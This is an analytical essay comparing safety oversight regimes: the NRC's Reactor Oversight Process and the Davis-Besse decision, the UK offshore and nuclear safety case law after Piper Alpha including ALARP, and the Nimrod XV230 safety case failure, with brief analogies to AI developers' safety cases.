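The NRC checks on operators through its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) lists the seven "cornerstones" of the process. Three concern the reactor: the events that start accidents, the systems that limit them, and the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The others are emergency preparedness, public radiation safety, worker radiation safety, and security.

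An inspector who notices a problem first asks whether it amounts to a performance deficiency. Under the NRC's long-standing definition, the operator must have failed to meet a requirement or standard, for a reason that it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected. The standard can be one that the operator set for itself, so a finding does not always involve a violation. Inspectors drop minor deficiencies and grade the rest by colour. For findings about the reactor, the colour usually depends on the estimated increase in core damage frequency:

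- green: less than 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year;
- white: between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000;
- yellow: between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000;
- red: more than 1 in 10,000.

The estimate depends on how long the problem lasted, so the same fault gets a worse grade if the operator is slow to find it. In an invented example, a broken emergency pump raises the rate of core damage by 20 in a million per year. If the operator finds and repairs it within a week, the increase averaged over the year is about 0.4 in a million, and the finding is green. If nobody notices for 73 days, a fifth of a year, the increase is 4 in a million and the finding is white.

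A green finding that involves a violation normally brings no fine. The NRC still records the violation, but as "non-cited", as long as the operator restores compliance and enters the problem in its corrective action programme. There are exceptions for deliberate violations and some repeated ones.

More serious findings go into the Action Matrix, together with performance indicators that operators report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A simplified version of the matrix follows.

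| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results | Carries out the standard "baseline" inspections |
| 2 | White results | Adds an inspection of the operator's diagnosis and repair |
| 3 | A yellow result | Adds a broader inspection, including whether the problem extends further |
| 4 | A red result, several yellows or prolonged poor performance | Examines the whole plant's performance, and may demand commitments or issue orders |
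| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not allow the plant to operate |

Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025 and the other five were in the second.

In January 2026, the Commission decided that several white results will no longer add up to move a plant from the second column of the matrix to the third, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), a memorandum recording the decision. The Commission also decided that a white finding the operator identified itself will not count in the matrix, although inspectors will still follow it up.

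A good argument for the second change is that corrective action depends on employees recording problems, and they will record fewer if each entry brings more inspectors. The first change is harder to defend on safety grounds. Three white findings may be unrelated, but they may also have a common cause, such as an understaffed maintenance department, and the old rule gave the NRC a reason to look for one.

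### Davis-Besse, 2001 to 2002

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor near Toledo, operated at the time by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office), describes the lid of the reactor vessel as an 80-ton carbon steel cap, 18 feet across and six inches thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and contain the mechanisms that move the control rods. The water in the vessel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes carbon steel if it leaks.

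Another plant had found cracks in its nozzles. Cracks that run around a nozzle are especially dangerous, because the nozzle can break off and shoot out of the lid, leaving a hole through which the reactor loses its cooling water. On 3 August 2001 the NRC issued Bulletin 2001-01, which asked operators of the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. An operator that planned to inspect later had to explain why its plant would comply with the regulations until then. The inspection requires a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel.

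NRC staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December, and on 21 November they sent it to the Commission for information. Eight days later, the director of the NRC's reactor office concluded that the plant could safely operate until 16 February if FirstEnergy took certain precautions, including putting an additional dedicated operator in the control room. FirstEnergy accepted the new date, and the NRC never issued the order.

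The company shut the reactor down in February and found cracked nozzles. On 7 March it found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel to the stainless steel lining inside, probably over several years. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. It had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

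If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water. The emergency systems might well have worked, but GAO thought that if they had failed, the core would probably have melted and released radioactive material. GAO called the incident the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. The NRC later graded the finding red and allowed the plant to restart in March 2004.

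### A risk estimate that left out the corrosion

The NRC relied partly on a probabilistic risk assessment, in which its staff estimated how likely a nozzle was to break off before the inspection and lead to core damage. The result depends heavily on how often nozzles break off, which depends on the number and length of the cracks. Nobody could establish this without shutting the reactor down. This kind of estimate also does not account for a lid that has corroded from six inches of steel to a thin lining.

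GAO hired three professors of nuclear engineering to review the NRC's estimate. They found substantial problems, and GAO concluded that it understated the risk.

The Commission defended itself in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), a letter from the NRC's chairman to its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Meserve points out that the inspection found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted, and that none was an immediate hazard. The staff did not know about the corrosion, so he considers it unfair to judge their decision about cracks by what FirstEnergy found afterwards.

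This is a fair defence of the people who estimated the cracks. Finding cracks of the predicted sizes is better evidence than seven weeks without an accident, which would have been likely even if the estimate had been several times too low. But to decide whether the plant could keep running, the NRC needed to know about every important way leaking nozzles could cause an accident, and its staff could greatly underestimate the danger even if they were right about the cracks.

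The NRC's resident inspectors at the plant already had some of the missing information. According to GAO, they knew that boric acid had built up on the lid and clogged air monitors, but they did not realise what this could mean. They also did not fully report it to colleagues, some of whom might have recognised the problem. The NRC had known for years that corrosion and cracking could affect plants of this kind, but it did not consider them an immediate concern and had not adapted its inspections to look for them.

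The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" during the years when the lid was probably corroding. That rating led to fewer inspections and questions, which made the NRC less likely to learn that the rating was wrong.

FirstEnergy had the first opportunity to find the corrosion, and Criterion XVI applied to the company throughout. GAO notes that the company was not correctly identifying the source of the deposits, a step that would have led it to the leak. In January 2006 the Justice Department announced that the company would pay $28 million and had acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees knowingly made false statements to the NRC while arguing for operation beyond 31 December.

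A stricter deadline would have done little, while better inspections in 2000 would have helped much more. Shutting down on 31 December would have revealed the cavity about seven weeks earlier, which was worthwhile given the state of the lining, but by then acid had been corroding the reactor head for years.

### Whether the NRC was reluctant to act

The Inspector General's December 2002 report mainly criticised the decision to let the plant run. Meserve quotes its five findings and answers each on behalf of the Commission, which unanimously rejected four and accepted part of the fifth.

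The most serious accusation was the Inspector General's finding that the decision was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. Meserve replied that the NRC considers the burden on operators only after it is satisfied about safety, and that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern prevented operation until 16 February. The Inspector General's report had recorded this agreement, which is strong evidence that the staff did not knowingly trade safety for money. It can't show whether they would have been as easily satisfied if a shutdown had cost nothing.

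The Inspector General also thought that the NRC had informally begun to require absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant down, when it should have asked whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. Meserve denied this. He said that an order based on a violation of the technical specifications would have required proof of a leak, but the staff had intended to base their order on the lack of reasonable assurance, which required no such proof.

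The two sides disagreed about whether the order was a real threat. The director of the reactor office told the Inspector General that he had never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. The Inspector General found that all the responsible staff, including the general counsel's office, had agreed to the order, and saw no sign that they shared the director's doubt. Meserve replied that no senior member of staff remembered the director raising this doubt, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. This answers the charge that the agency lacked the power to act, but if the director told the Inspector General the truth, the official in charge of using that power never intended to issue the order.

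The Inspector General found that the 31 December deadline had no scientific basis. Staff had chosen it because it gave plants five months to fit in an inspection, and they had no good answer when colleagues asked why it was safer than 1 January. An NRC official said in *Regulating the NRC*, a public radio report (Schaefer, 2002), that the date was not a regulatory requirement. Meserve stressed that the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later inspection, so the staff had followed the bulletin.

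Almost no deadline could be justified in answer to the question about 1 January, because one more day rarely makes a measurable difference, and the same is true of each day after that. In the bulletin, the NRC had asked FirstEnergy to show that waiting was safe. Once NRC staff had to justify 31 December in particular, the burden of proof had in practice shifted to them. A date in a regulation would have been just as arbitrary, but FirstEnergy would have needed an exemption to miss it.

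GAO found that even the understated risk estimate exceeded the levels of risk that the NRC generally accepts. Better information about the lid would have strengthened the case for a shutdown, but the estimate the agency already had counted against its decision.

The number did not settle whether to shut the plant down, because the NRC had no guidance on when to do so. It instead used its guidance on licence changes, which has five safety principles and treats its numerical limits as indicative. NRC staff explained to the commissioners' assistants how the decision was consistent with all five principles, according to an audit finding that Lochbaum (2004), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted to the Senate. Yet GAO found that the staff had initially decided that several of the safety factors were not met, and GAO could not tell whether or how FirstEnergy had later met them.

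The guidance was written for licence changes and was a poor fit for Davis-Besse. If the NRC refuses a licence change, the operator can keep running the plant under the existing terms. At Davis-Besse, the plant's existing condition was in doubt, so a refusal meant shutting the plant down.

The NRC did not publish its reasons until December 2002, more than a year after the decision. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented the reasons earlier and made sure that the staff and FirstEnergy had the same detailed understanding of the precautions. One misunderstanding concerned the extra control-room operator, but Meserve said that the staff resolved it quickly and that it did not affect the risk assessment.

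GAO concluded that the decision process lacked credibility, but that the records were too thin to judge whether the decision itself was reasonable. The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft was not balanced. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, went further than GAO in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* and accused the NRC of having a brain but "no spine".

The evidence supports a milder version of that charge. The NRC did threaten an order, which probably helped. FirstEnergy shut down six weeks earlier than it had wanted and took extra precautions. But the agency accepted a compromise about halfway between the two dates, based on a figure above its usual limits, and wrote down its reasons only after the plant had become a scandal. A greater willingness to use its powers would not have helped the NRC find the corrosion, and even with better information the agency would still have had to decide how much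 doubt justifies a shutdown.

### Inspections since Davis-Besse

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, an NRC task force made 51 recommendations in September 2002. By 2004 the agency had required more thorough examinations of reactor vessels and improved its inspectors' training. GAO still found that the NRC had no plans to improve how it spots early signs of decline, decides on shutdowns, or checks whether its responses to past incidents have worked. The NRC rejected GAO's recommendations on the first two.

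In March 2026 the Commission approved a reduction in its baseline inspections, which the NRC expects to be about 38%. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) sets out the details. A team will still inspect each plant's corrective action programme, but only every three years and with a narrower scope. *Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of NRC slides by Obadina and Siwy, describes a team of two instead of four. An annual engineering inspection will also move to every three years. The Commission wants inspectors to broaden their skills as the agency shifts resources from oversight to licensing.

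The NRC explains that some inspections took a great deal of effort and produced "very few findings or safety benefits". That is a reasonable ground for cutting them if plants really are well run. But Davis-Besse also looked well run, and inspectors may find little because there is little to find or because they are looking in the wrong place. To guard against this, the Commission told staff to support any reduction with data and ensure that the remaining inspections still catch declining performance as early as possible. It also allows staff to restore inspections if safety performance drops significantly.

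Nuclear News reports that the licensing proposal of July 2026 includes an optional, streamlined alternative to the quality assurance rules in Appendix B. Its requirements would vary more with the importance of the equipment, and the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers where it considered this appropriate. If fewer inspectors rely more on operators' own corrective action, the wording of the duty to find and fix problems will matter more than under Appendix B.

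## British offshore and nuclear law, where operation depends on the safety case

In British waters, an oil company may not operate a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. If the company later fails to follow the procedures described in that case, it commits an offence. This regime dates from the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which detailed rules and government inspections had failed to prevent. Britain's nuclear operators also write safety cases, from which they derive binding limits on how they run their plants.

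### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the first pump. Gas condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines carrying gas from neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died.

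In his inquiry report of November 1990, Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, thought this was the most likely sequence of events. The platform had a permit-to-work system, which should have stopped anyone from starting a pump under repair, but staff had followed it loosely for a long time. A government inspector had visited the month before the accident, but Cullen considered the inspection too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

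At the time of the Piper Alpha explosion, offshore law prescribed equipment such as fire pumps and lifeboats in detail. The platform had fire pumps, but staff had set them to manual to protect divers working near the water intakes, and nobody could reach the controls after the explosion. Cullen thought many of the rules should have set objectives instead of imposing solutions. A company could comply with every rule without working out how one fire might disable several protections at once.

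Cullen recommended that the operator or owner of every installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance. The safety case's first purpose was to make the company satisfy itself that its operations were safe. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. He thought some matters would still need detailed rules.

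The first safety case regulations followed in 1992, and the government replaced them in 2005 and again in 2015. The latest set implements a European directive that the European Commission modelled on the British regime.

### Getting a safety case accepted

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator of a new production platform to notify the regulator of the design early enough to act on any comments. The operator must then submit the safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. For a mobile drilling rig, the period is three months. The regulator is HSE acting jointly with the Secretary of State. The version in force since April 2026 also covers carbon storage and hydrogen operations, for which HSE acts alone.

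Under regulation 16, the case must contain enough detail to demonstrate that:

- the company's management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with safety law and manages its contractors satisfactorily;
- it has adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it has assessed how likely those accidents are and what their consequences would be, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks.

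Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and the regulation requires the case to cover only what the operator could reasonably be expected to address when submitting it. The operator still has to make an argument about the whole platform, which the old rules on lifeboats and pumps did not require.

The operator must also arrange for an independent verifier to examine the parts of the platform whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, and the parts intended to prevent or limit one. The verifier may not examine anything it has been responsible for. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has about the list of critical parts. After considering the verifier's views, the operator must include with the safety case a statement that the list and the maintenance scheme are suitable. The regulator therefore does not have to rely entirely on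 the operator's account of its equipment.

If the regulator rejects a platform's safety case, the platform cannot legally operate. The operator can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the rejection stands during the appeal.

### The duty to follow the case

Regulation 28 requires the operator to ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. Suppose the case says that before opening a gas pipe, technicians will close two valves and release the gas trapped between them. If one valve is stuck and they do the job with only the other closed, the operator has broken the law even if no gas leaks.

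The operator has two possible defences, and in a criminal trial it would have to prove one of them. The first applies if following the procedure was not in the best interests of health and safety in the circumstances, and there was too little time to revise the case. A manager who sends workers away from their assigned muster point because it is full of smoke would have a strong defence. The technicians' employer would not, because it could have postponed the job. The second applies if someone else's failure in a separate legal duty to cooperate caused the breach, and the operator had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

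Departing from the safety case is an offence, with a maximum penalty in the higher courts of two years' imprisonment, a fine, or both. Inspectors can also respond without prosecuting. An improvement notice gives the operator a period to correct a breach, and a prohibition notice stops an activity that risks serious personal injury. The regulator can therefore still treat a departure from the case mainly as something to correct.

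Regulation 28 covers "procedures and arrangements", which are things the operator does, and doesn't obviously cover predictions. If the safety case estimates that a gas detector will fail once in 100 tests and it fails five times, the operator may well have followed every procedure. Other duties would apply, including the duties to keep critical equipment in good repair and to revise the case when appropriate. Under similar wording, an AI developer whose filter became less effective than its safety case predicted might not be in breach, so a legislature that wanted the predicted success rate to be binding would have to specify that in the law.

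An operator may also have to do more than follow the accepted case. If its activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, regulation 29 requires it to reduce that risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and to tell the regulator within 24 hours of acting.

### Revisions, reviews and suspension

An operator that wants to make a material change to its safety case must normally send the revised version to the regulator at least three months in advance, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. OEUK, the offshore industry's trade association, quotes HSE's guidance that a material change is likely to be one that changes the basis on which HSE accepted the original case. Such a change can be a physical modification or a change in management.

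As under section 50.59 in the United States, the operator initially decides whether it needs permission. The British test is general, whereas the American rule has eight specific criteria. OEUK acknowledges that the decision can be difficult, publishes worked examples and encourages companies to consult HSE. When principles replace rules, the industry often ends up writing some of the detail itself, as it has here.

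Operators must also review the whole case thoroughly at least every five years, and whenever the regulator directs them to. They must send the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing a routine review. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, the purpose is to give operators, workers and the regulator confidence that the case remains "fundamentally sound". Such a review can catch gradual changes that nobody would have reported as material, such as a platform losing a few experienced staff each year.

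The regulator can itself order a revision, but it must explain why each change is necessary and allow at least 28 days. If it does not accept the operator's response, it may suspend the safety case, and the platform must then stop operating. Regulation 26 also lets the regulator prohibit operation directly, by notifying the operator that the measures proposed in a safety case are insufficient to meet the law's requirements. Both decisions remain in force during an appeal.

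These powers would have prevented some of the argument over Davis-Besse, where officials later gave conflicting accounts of whether the NRC had a legal basis for ordering a shutdown. But the British regulator would still need a reason to think the safety case inadequate, and it would not find one in a case that omitted corrosion of the reactor's lid.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

British safety law often requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" or to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal documents. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949).

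Mr Edwards died when part of an underground mine road collapsed on him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which argued that shoring up the road would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, a training summary of the case. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the roof and sides of such roads to be secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

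The Court of Appeal decided for the widow. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only if the risk is insignificant compared with that sacrifice, so that there is a "gross disproportion" between them. A precaution can therefore be compulsory even if it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's approach circulated by pipeline operators, expresses the test as a formula. A measure is not reasonably practicable if

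cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

HSE does not fix a single value for the factor, which is always above 1 and depends on matters such as the size of the risk.

Take a platform on which an explosion would kill ten people and has a probability of one in 1,000 per year. (All the figures here are invented.) The expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year. A blast wall would halve this, and the platform will operate for another 20 years, so the wall would prevent

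0.005 × 20 = 0.1 deaths.

If the analyst values preventing a death at £2 million, the estimated benefit is £200,000. Suppose that a factor of 5 is appropriate, meaning that the operator may refuse to build a wall only if it costs more than five times its estimated benefit. The operator must then build a wall costing £600,000, which is three times the benefit, but may refuse one costing £3 million, which is 15 times the benefit.

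That refusal depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If the probability of an explosion is one in 200 per year, the benefit of the wall rises to £1 million. The cost-to-benefit ratio for the £3 million wall falls to 3, and the wall becomes compulsory. HSE recognises that operators often have limited information about accident frequencies and expected deaths. It wants them to test how much the result changes under different assumptions, especially when they use the calculation to reject a measure. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the operator must also subtract any new risks from the benefit, such as the risk that workers could die while installing the wall.

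The ALARP test sets no fixed level of safety, so a British operator that finds a cheap way to reduce a significant risk normally has to use it. A US reactor operator, by contrast, has done enough once it meets the cladding temperature limit, even if it could achieve a lower temperature at little cost. The disadvantage of the ALARP test is that a company may not learn its judgement was wrong until an inspector or a court disagrees.

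The law is less settled than HSE's guidance suggests. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 case about factory noise, Lord Mance of the Supreme Court called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, according to SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. If courts gave cost and risk equal weight, the operator in the example could refuse to build even the £600,000 wall.

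### Nuclear site licences

A company needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 to run a nuclear power station in Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each licence, and breaching one is an offence. Several of them concern safety cases.

Condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases from design to decommissioning. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. That case must identify the limits and conditions necessary for safety, which the licence calls operating rules, and the licensee must comply with them at all times. If the analysis of a reactor assumes that its coolant stays below a certain temperature, that temperature can become an operating rule, but the rest of the safety case's argument does not bind the licensee in the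 same way.

Under condition 22, the licensee must control modifications and classify them by their importance to safety. ONR can require the licensee to get its agreement before making the most important ones. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews of the safety case, which operators usually carry out every ten years.

Nuclear licensees assess their own safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines a sample rather than formally accepting every case, and licensees need its permission only for selected steps, such as starting a reactor for the first time. Nuclear licensing therefore depends somewhat less on a single act of acceptance than the offshore regime does.

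At Hunterston B in Scotland, for example, the reactor cores consisted of graphite bricks that cracked with age. Too many cracks could distort the channels through which the control rods enter. The operator, EDF, shut down reactor 3 for an inspection in March 2018 and found more cracks than the 350 its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when ONR permitted about six months of operation on the basis of a new safety case with a higher limit.

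The crack limit worked as a requirement because EDF could not simply keep operating past it. But EDF could raise the limit by doing more analysis and persuading ONR. Some people will see this as moving the limit to suit the reactor. It was reasonable only if the new analysis justified the higher number, and ONR needed its own specialists to judge that.

ONR sets out what its inspectors should look for in its *Safety Assessment Principles*. They are guidance and do not have the force of law. They ask for deterministic and probabilistic analysis in the same safety case:

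1. Design basis analysis tests the plant's protections against assumed faults. It generally covers internal faults expected more often than once in 100,000 years.
2. Probabilistic analysis estimates the plant's total risk.
3. Severe accident analysis considers what would happen if the protections failed, and what staff could still do.

For the second kind of analysis, ONR uses pairs of numerical targets. The probability that an accident at the site kills any particular person living nearby should be below one in 10,000 per year, and the objective is one in a million. Once the plant meets the objective, inspectors need not press for more improvements, but the licensee must still reduce the risk further if reasonably practicable. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the objective is one in ten million per year. Buhl and colleagues' sketch used the same probability for a larger disaster.

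The combination resembles US practice, except that some US deterministic limits are regulations. In Britain the licensee proposes most of the specific limits and has to defend them.

### Whether safety cases have reduced accidents

Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weaker evidence that safety cases work than it sounds. If such a disaster would happen once every 30 years on average without safety cases, the chance of avoiding one for the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be about one in three.

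Other changes also make it hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. After the Cullen report, the industry got a new regulator and separate regulations on fires, emergency response, and the design of wells and platforms. If offshore work became safer, any of these could have contributed.

Buhl and colleagues point out that the nature of the risk makes it difficult to produce evidence that safety cases work. This is a fair reply to someone who infers from the lack of evidence that safety cases do not work, but it gives no reason to believe that they do. Having a safety case also does not guarantee safety, since the Nimrod military aircraft lost in 2006 had one.

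The government has reviewed the offshore regime. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, collected evidence for HSE on whether the regime was still "fit for purpose". When HSE asked whether a safety case is the most effective way to manage major accident hazards offshore, 20 of the 21 operators and other industry respondents who answered said it was, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. Burger concluded that the regime had achieved its objective, and HSE (2020) recommended keeping the regulations.

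The survey answers measure opinion, not progress towards the stated objective of reducing the risk of major accidents. Most respondents wrote safety cases, worked under them or inspected against them, and 72 operators and owners had moved to the 2015 rules, far more than answered the survey. Still, companies had an obvious reason to complain. Burger put the one-off cost of moving 320 installations to the 2015 regulations at about £43 million, or roughly £134,000 each. The industry's support despite such costs suggests that operators find safety cases useful, although Burger notes that the industry had helped design the system.

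The only operator to disagree in the survey said that the whole management system controls major hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this little weight because nobody else gave a similar answer. But participants in the workshops and interviews generally felt that safety cases were still getting longer and less usable. Workers are less likely to follow a procedure in a document they don't read.

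Oil and gas leaks are more frequent than disasters and can precede them, so they are a better measure of progress. The following totals come from the quarterly figures in OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026).

| Type of release | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 0 | 0 |
| Significant | 27 | 19 |
| Minor, reportable under Britain's general accident rules | 35 | 37 |
| Minor, reported only under the European directive's arrangements | 30 | 11 |
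| Total | 92 | 67 |

The total fell by 27%, but most of the fall was in minor releases that companies did not have to report under the general rules. The fall in significant releases is more encouraging, though one year's change is not much evidence of a trend, and the 2015 regulations applied in both years. The count may also be too low, because HSE (2025) found that some operators were failing to report releases correctly and had to submit reports later.

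HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* names failures of isolation, the practice of sealing off equipment before working on it, as one of the main causes of releases. Scott Templeton, an HSE specialist inspector quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices*, blames people not following the procedures rather than the written procedures themselves. HSE has also found poor risk assessments and records that do not match the actual equipment, so the paperwork is sometimes wrong too. HSE (2025) separately lists failure to comply with the safety case as a common failing, particularly on installations near the end of their lives.

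The Piper Alpha disaster began when workers started equipment that was unsafe to use during maintenance. Operators have had a legal duty to follow their safety cases since the 1990s. The duty may have made such lapses rarer, but HSE has had to find many of them through inspections and investigations, and it still finds crews who do not comply.

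## The Nimrod aircraft and the safety case written to comply

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent investigation. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

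### The fire on XV230

The aircraft, XV230, had just refuelled in mid-air. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment where a hot-air duct ignited it. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic system for putting it out.

The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's military aviation regulator, says it is at least as likely as not that no component failed. On that account, the valve and the duct worked as designed, and the crew and maintenance staff did their jobs correctly. A corrective action programme that looks for broken parts could easily miss a danger like this, whereas a safety case should examine how working parts affect each other. Experience with the fleet had also given some warning, since it had shown that fuel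 could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) blames the accident on seven factors, including the safety case, the original design, a history of fuel leaks that no longer alarmed anyone, and heavier use of an ageing fleet. He also blames cuts and reorganisation at the MOD, during which safety "slipped off the top of the agenda", according to a chapter of the review reproduced by UKMAMSOBA, a veterans' association.

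### How the MOD came to approve the safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the Nimrod safety case with the MOD's project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

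The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, took no part in this work, and very few of them knew the safety case existed. They would have had trouble consulting it, because the only computer terminal with full access was at a BAE Systems site.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Broadly, an open hazard is one that nobody has shown to be under control, and an unclassified hazard has no risk rating. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't be added. Haddon-Cave says the hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those nobody had closed or properly mitigated.

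The MOD nevertheless accepted the safety case as complete. Haddon-Cave recalls that the handover and sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". People can approve a document at a slide presentation without reading it. Anyone who had gone through the hazards one by one should have noticed how many were unresolved, even with little engineering knowledge.

### What the document got wrong

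The Military Aviation Authority lists several statements in the safety case that anyone could have checked against the aircraft or its records.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning |
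| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover some parts at all |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and one a fortnight by 2006 |

The leak estimate was far too low. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the estimate referred to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce that many leaks, with about 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night.

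Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If the aircraft is already safe, the safety case only has to record that, and the work becomes paperwork. The specific failures follow fairly naturally from this assumption. An author who takes the aircraft's safety for granted has little reason to visit it and look for the fire suppression system, or to ask a pilot when the duct is hot. The author is also likely to see an open hazard as an unfinished entry rather than a possible fire. Once the contractor has delivered the document, the customer has what it ordered, and a presentation is enough to close the project.

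Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but weaker evidence than it seemed. Much of that record came from younger aircraft with a lighter workload. It was also better evidence about common failures than about a rare combination of escaping fuel and a hot duct.

The errors could also reinforce each other. The Military Aviation Authority points out that a reader who believed the compartment had a suppression system would see less need to think hard about fire. An AI developer could make the same mistake by stating that a filter screens every request when one of its products bypasses the filter. Staff who trusted that statement might not test that product at all.

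### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks careless work is only part of the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that people who set out to make such an argument are prone to confirmation bias, meaning they look for evidence that supports their conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it. She prefers analysts to search instead for ways the system could cause harm.

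On the Nimrod, an analyst with Leveson's aim would have asked how fuel could reach the hot duct, and might have learned the answer from a few conversations at Kinloss. Haddon-Cave similarly complained that military safety cases argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and so became self-fulfilling prophecies.

This bias remains even under Buhl and colleagues' rule that a system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The reviewer starts out doubting the developer's claim that the system is safe, but the developer still writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence.

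Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias is a real risk. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the criticism credible, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that a good safety case also examines why the system may be unsafe. This partly avoids Leveson's objection, because a document that gives equal attention to danger is not a safety case in her narrow sense. The two sides may agree about what good analysts do and disagree mainly about whether asking for a safety case encourages them to do it.

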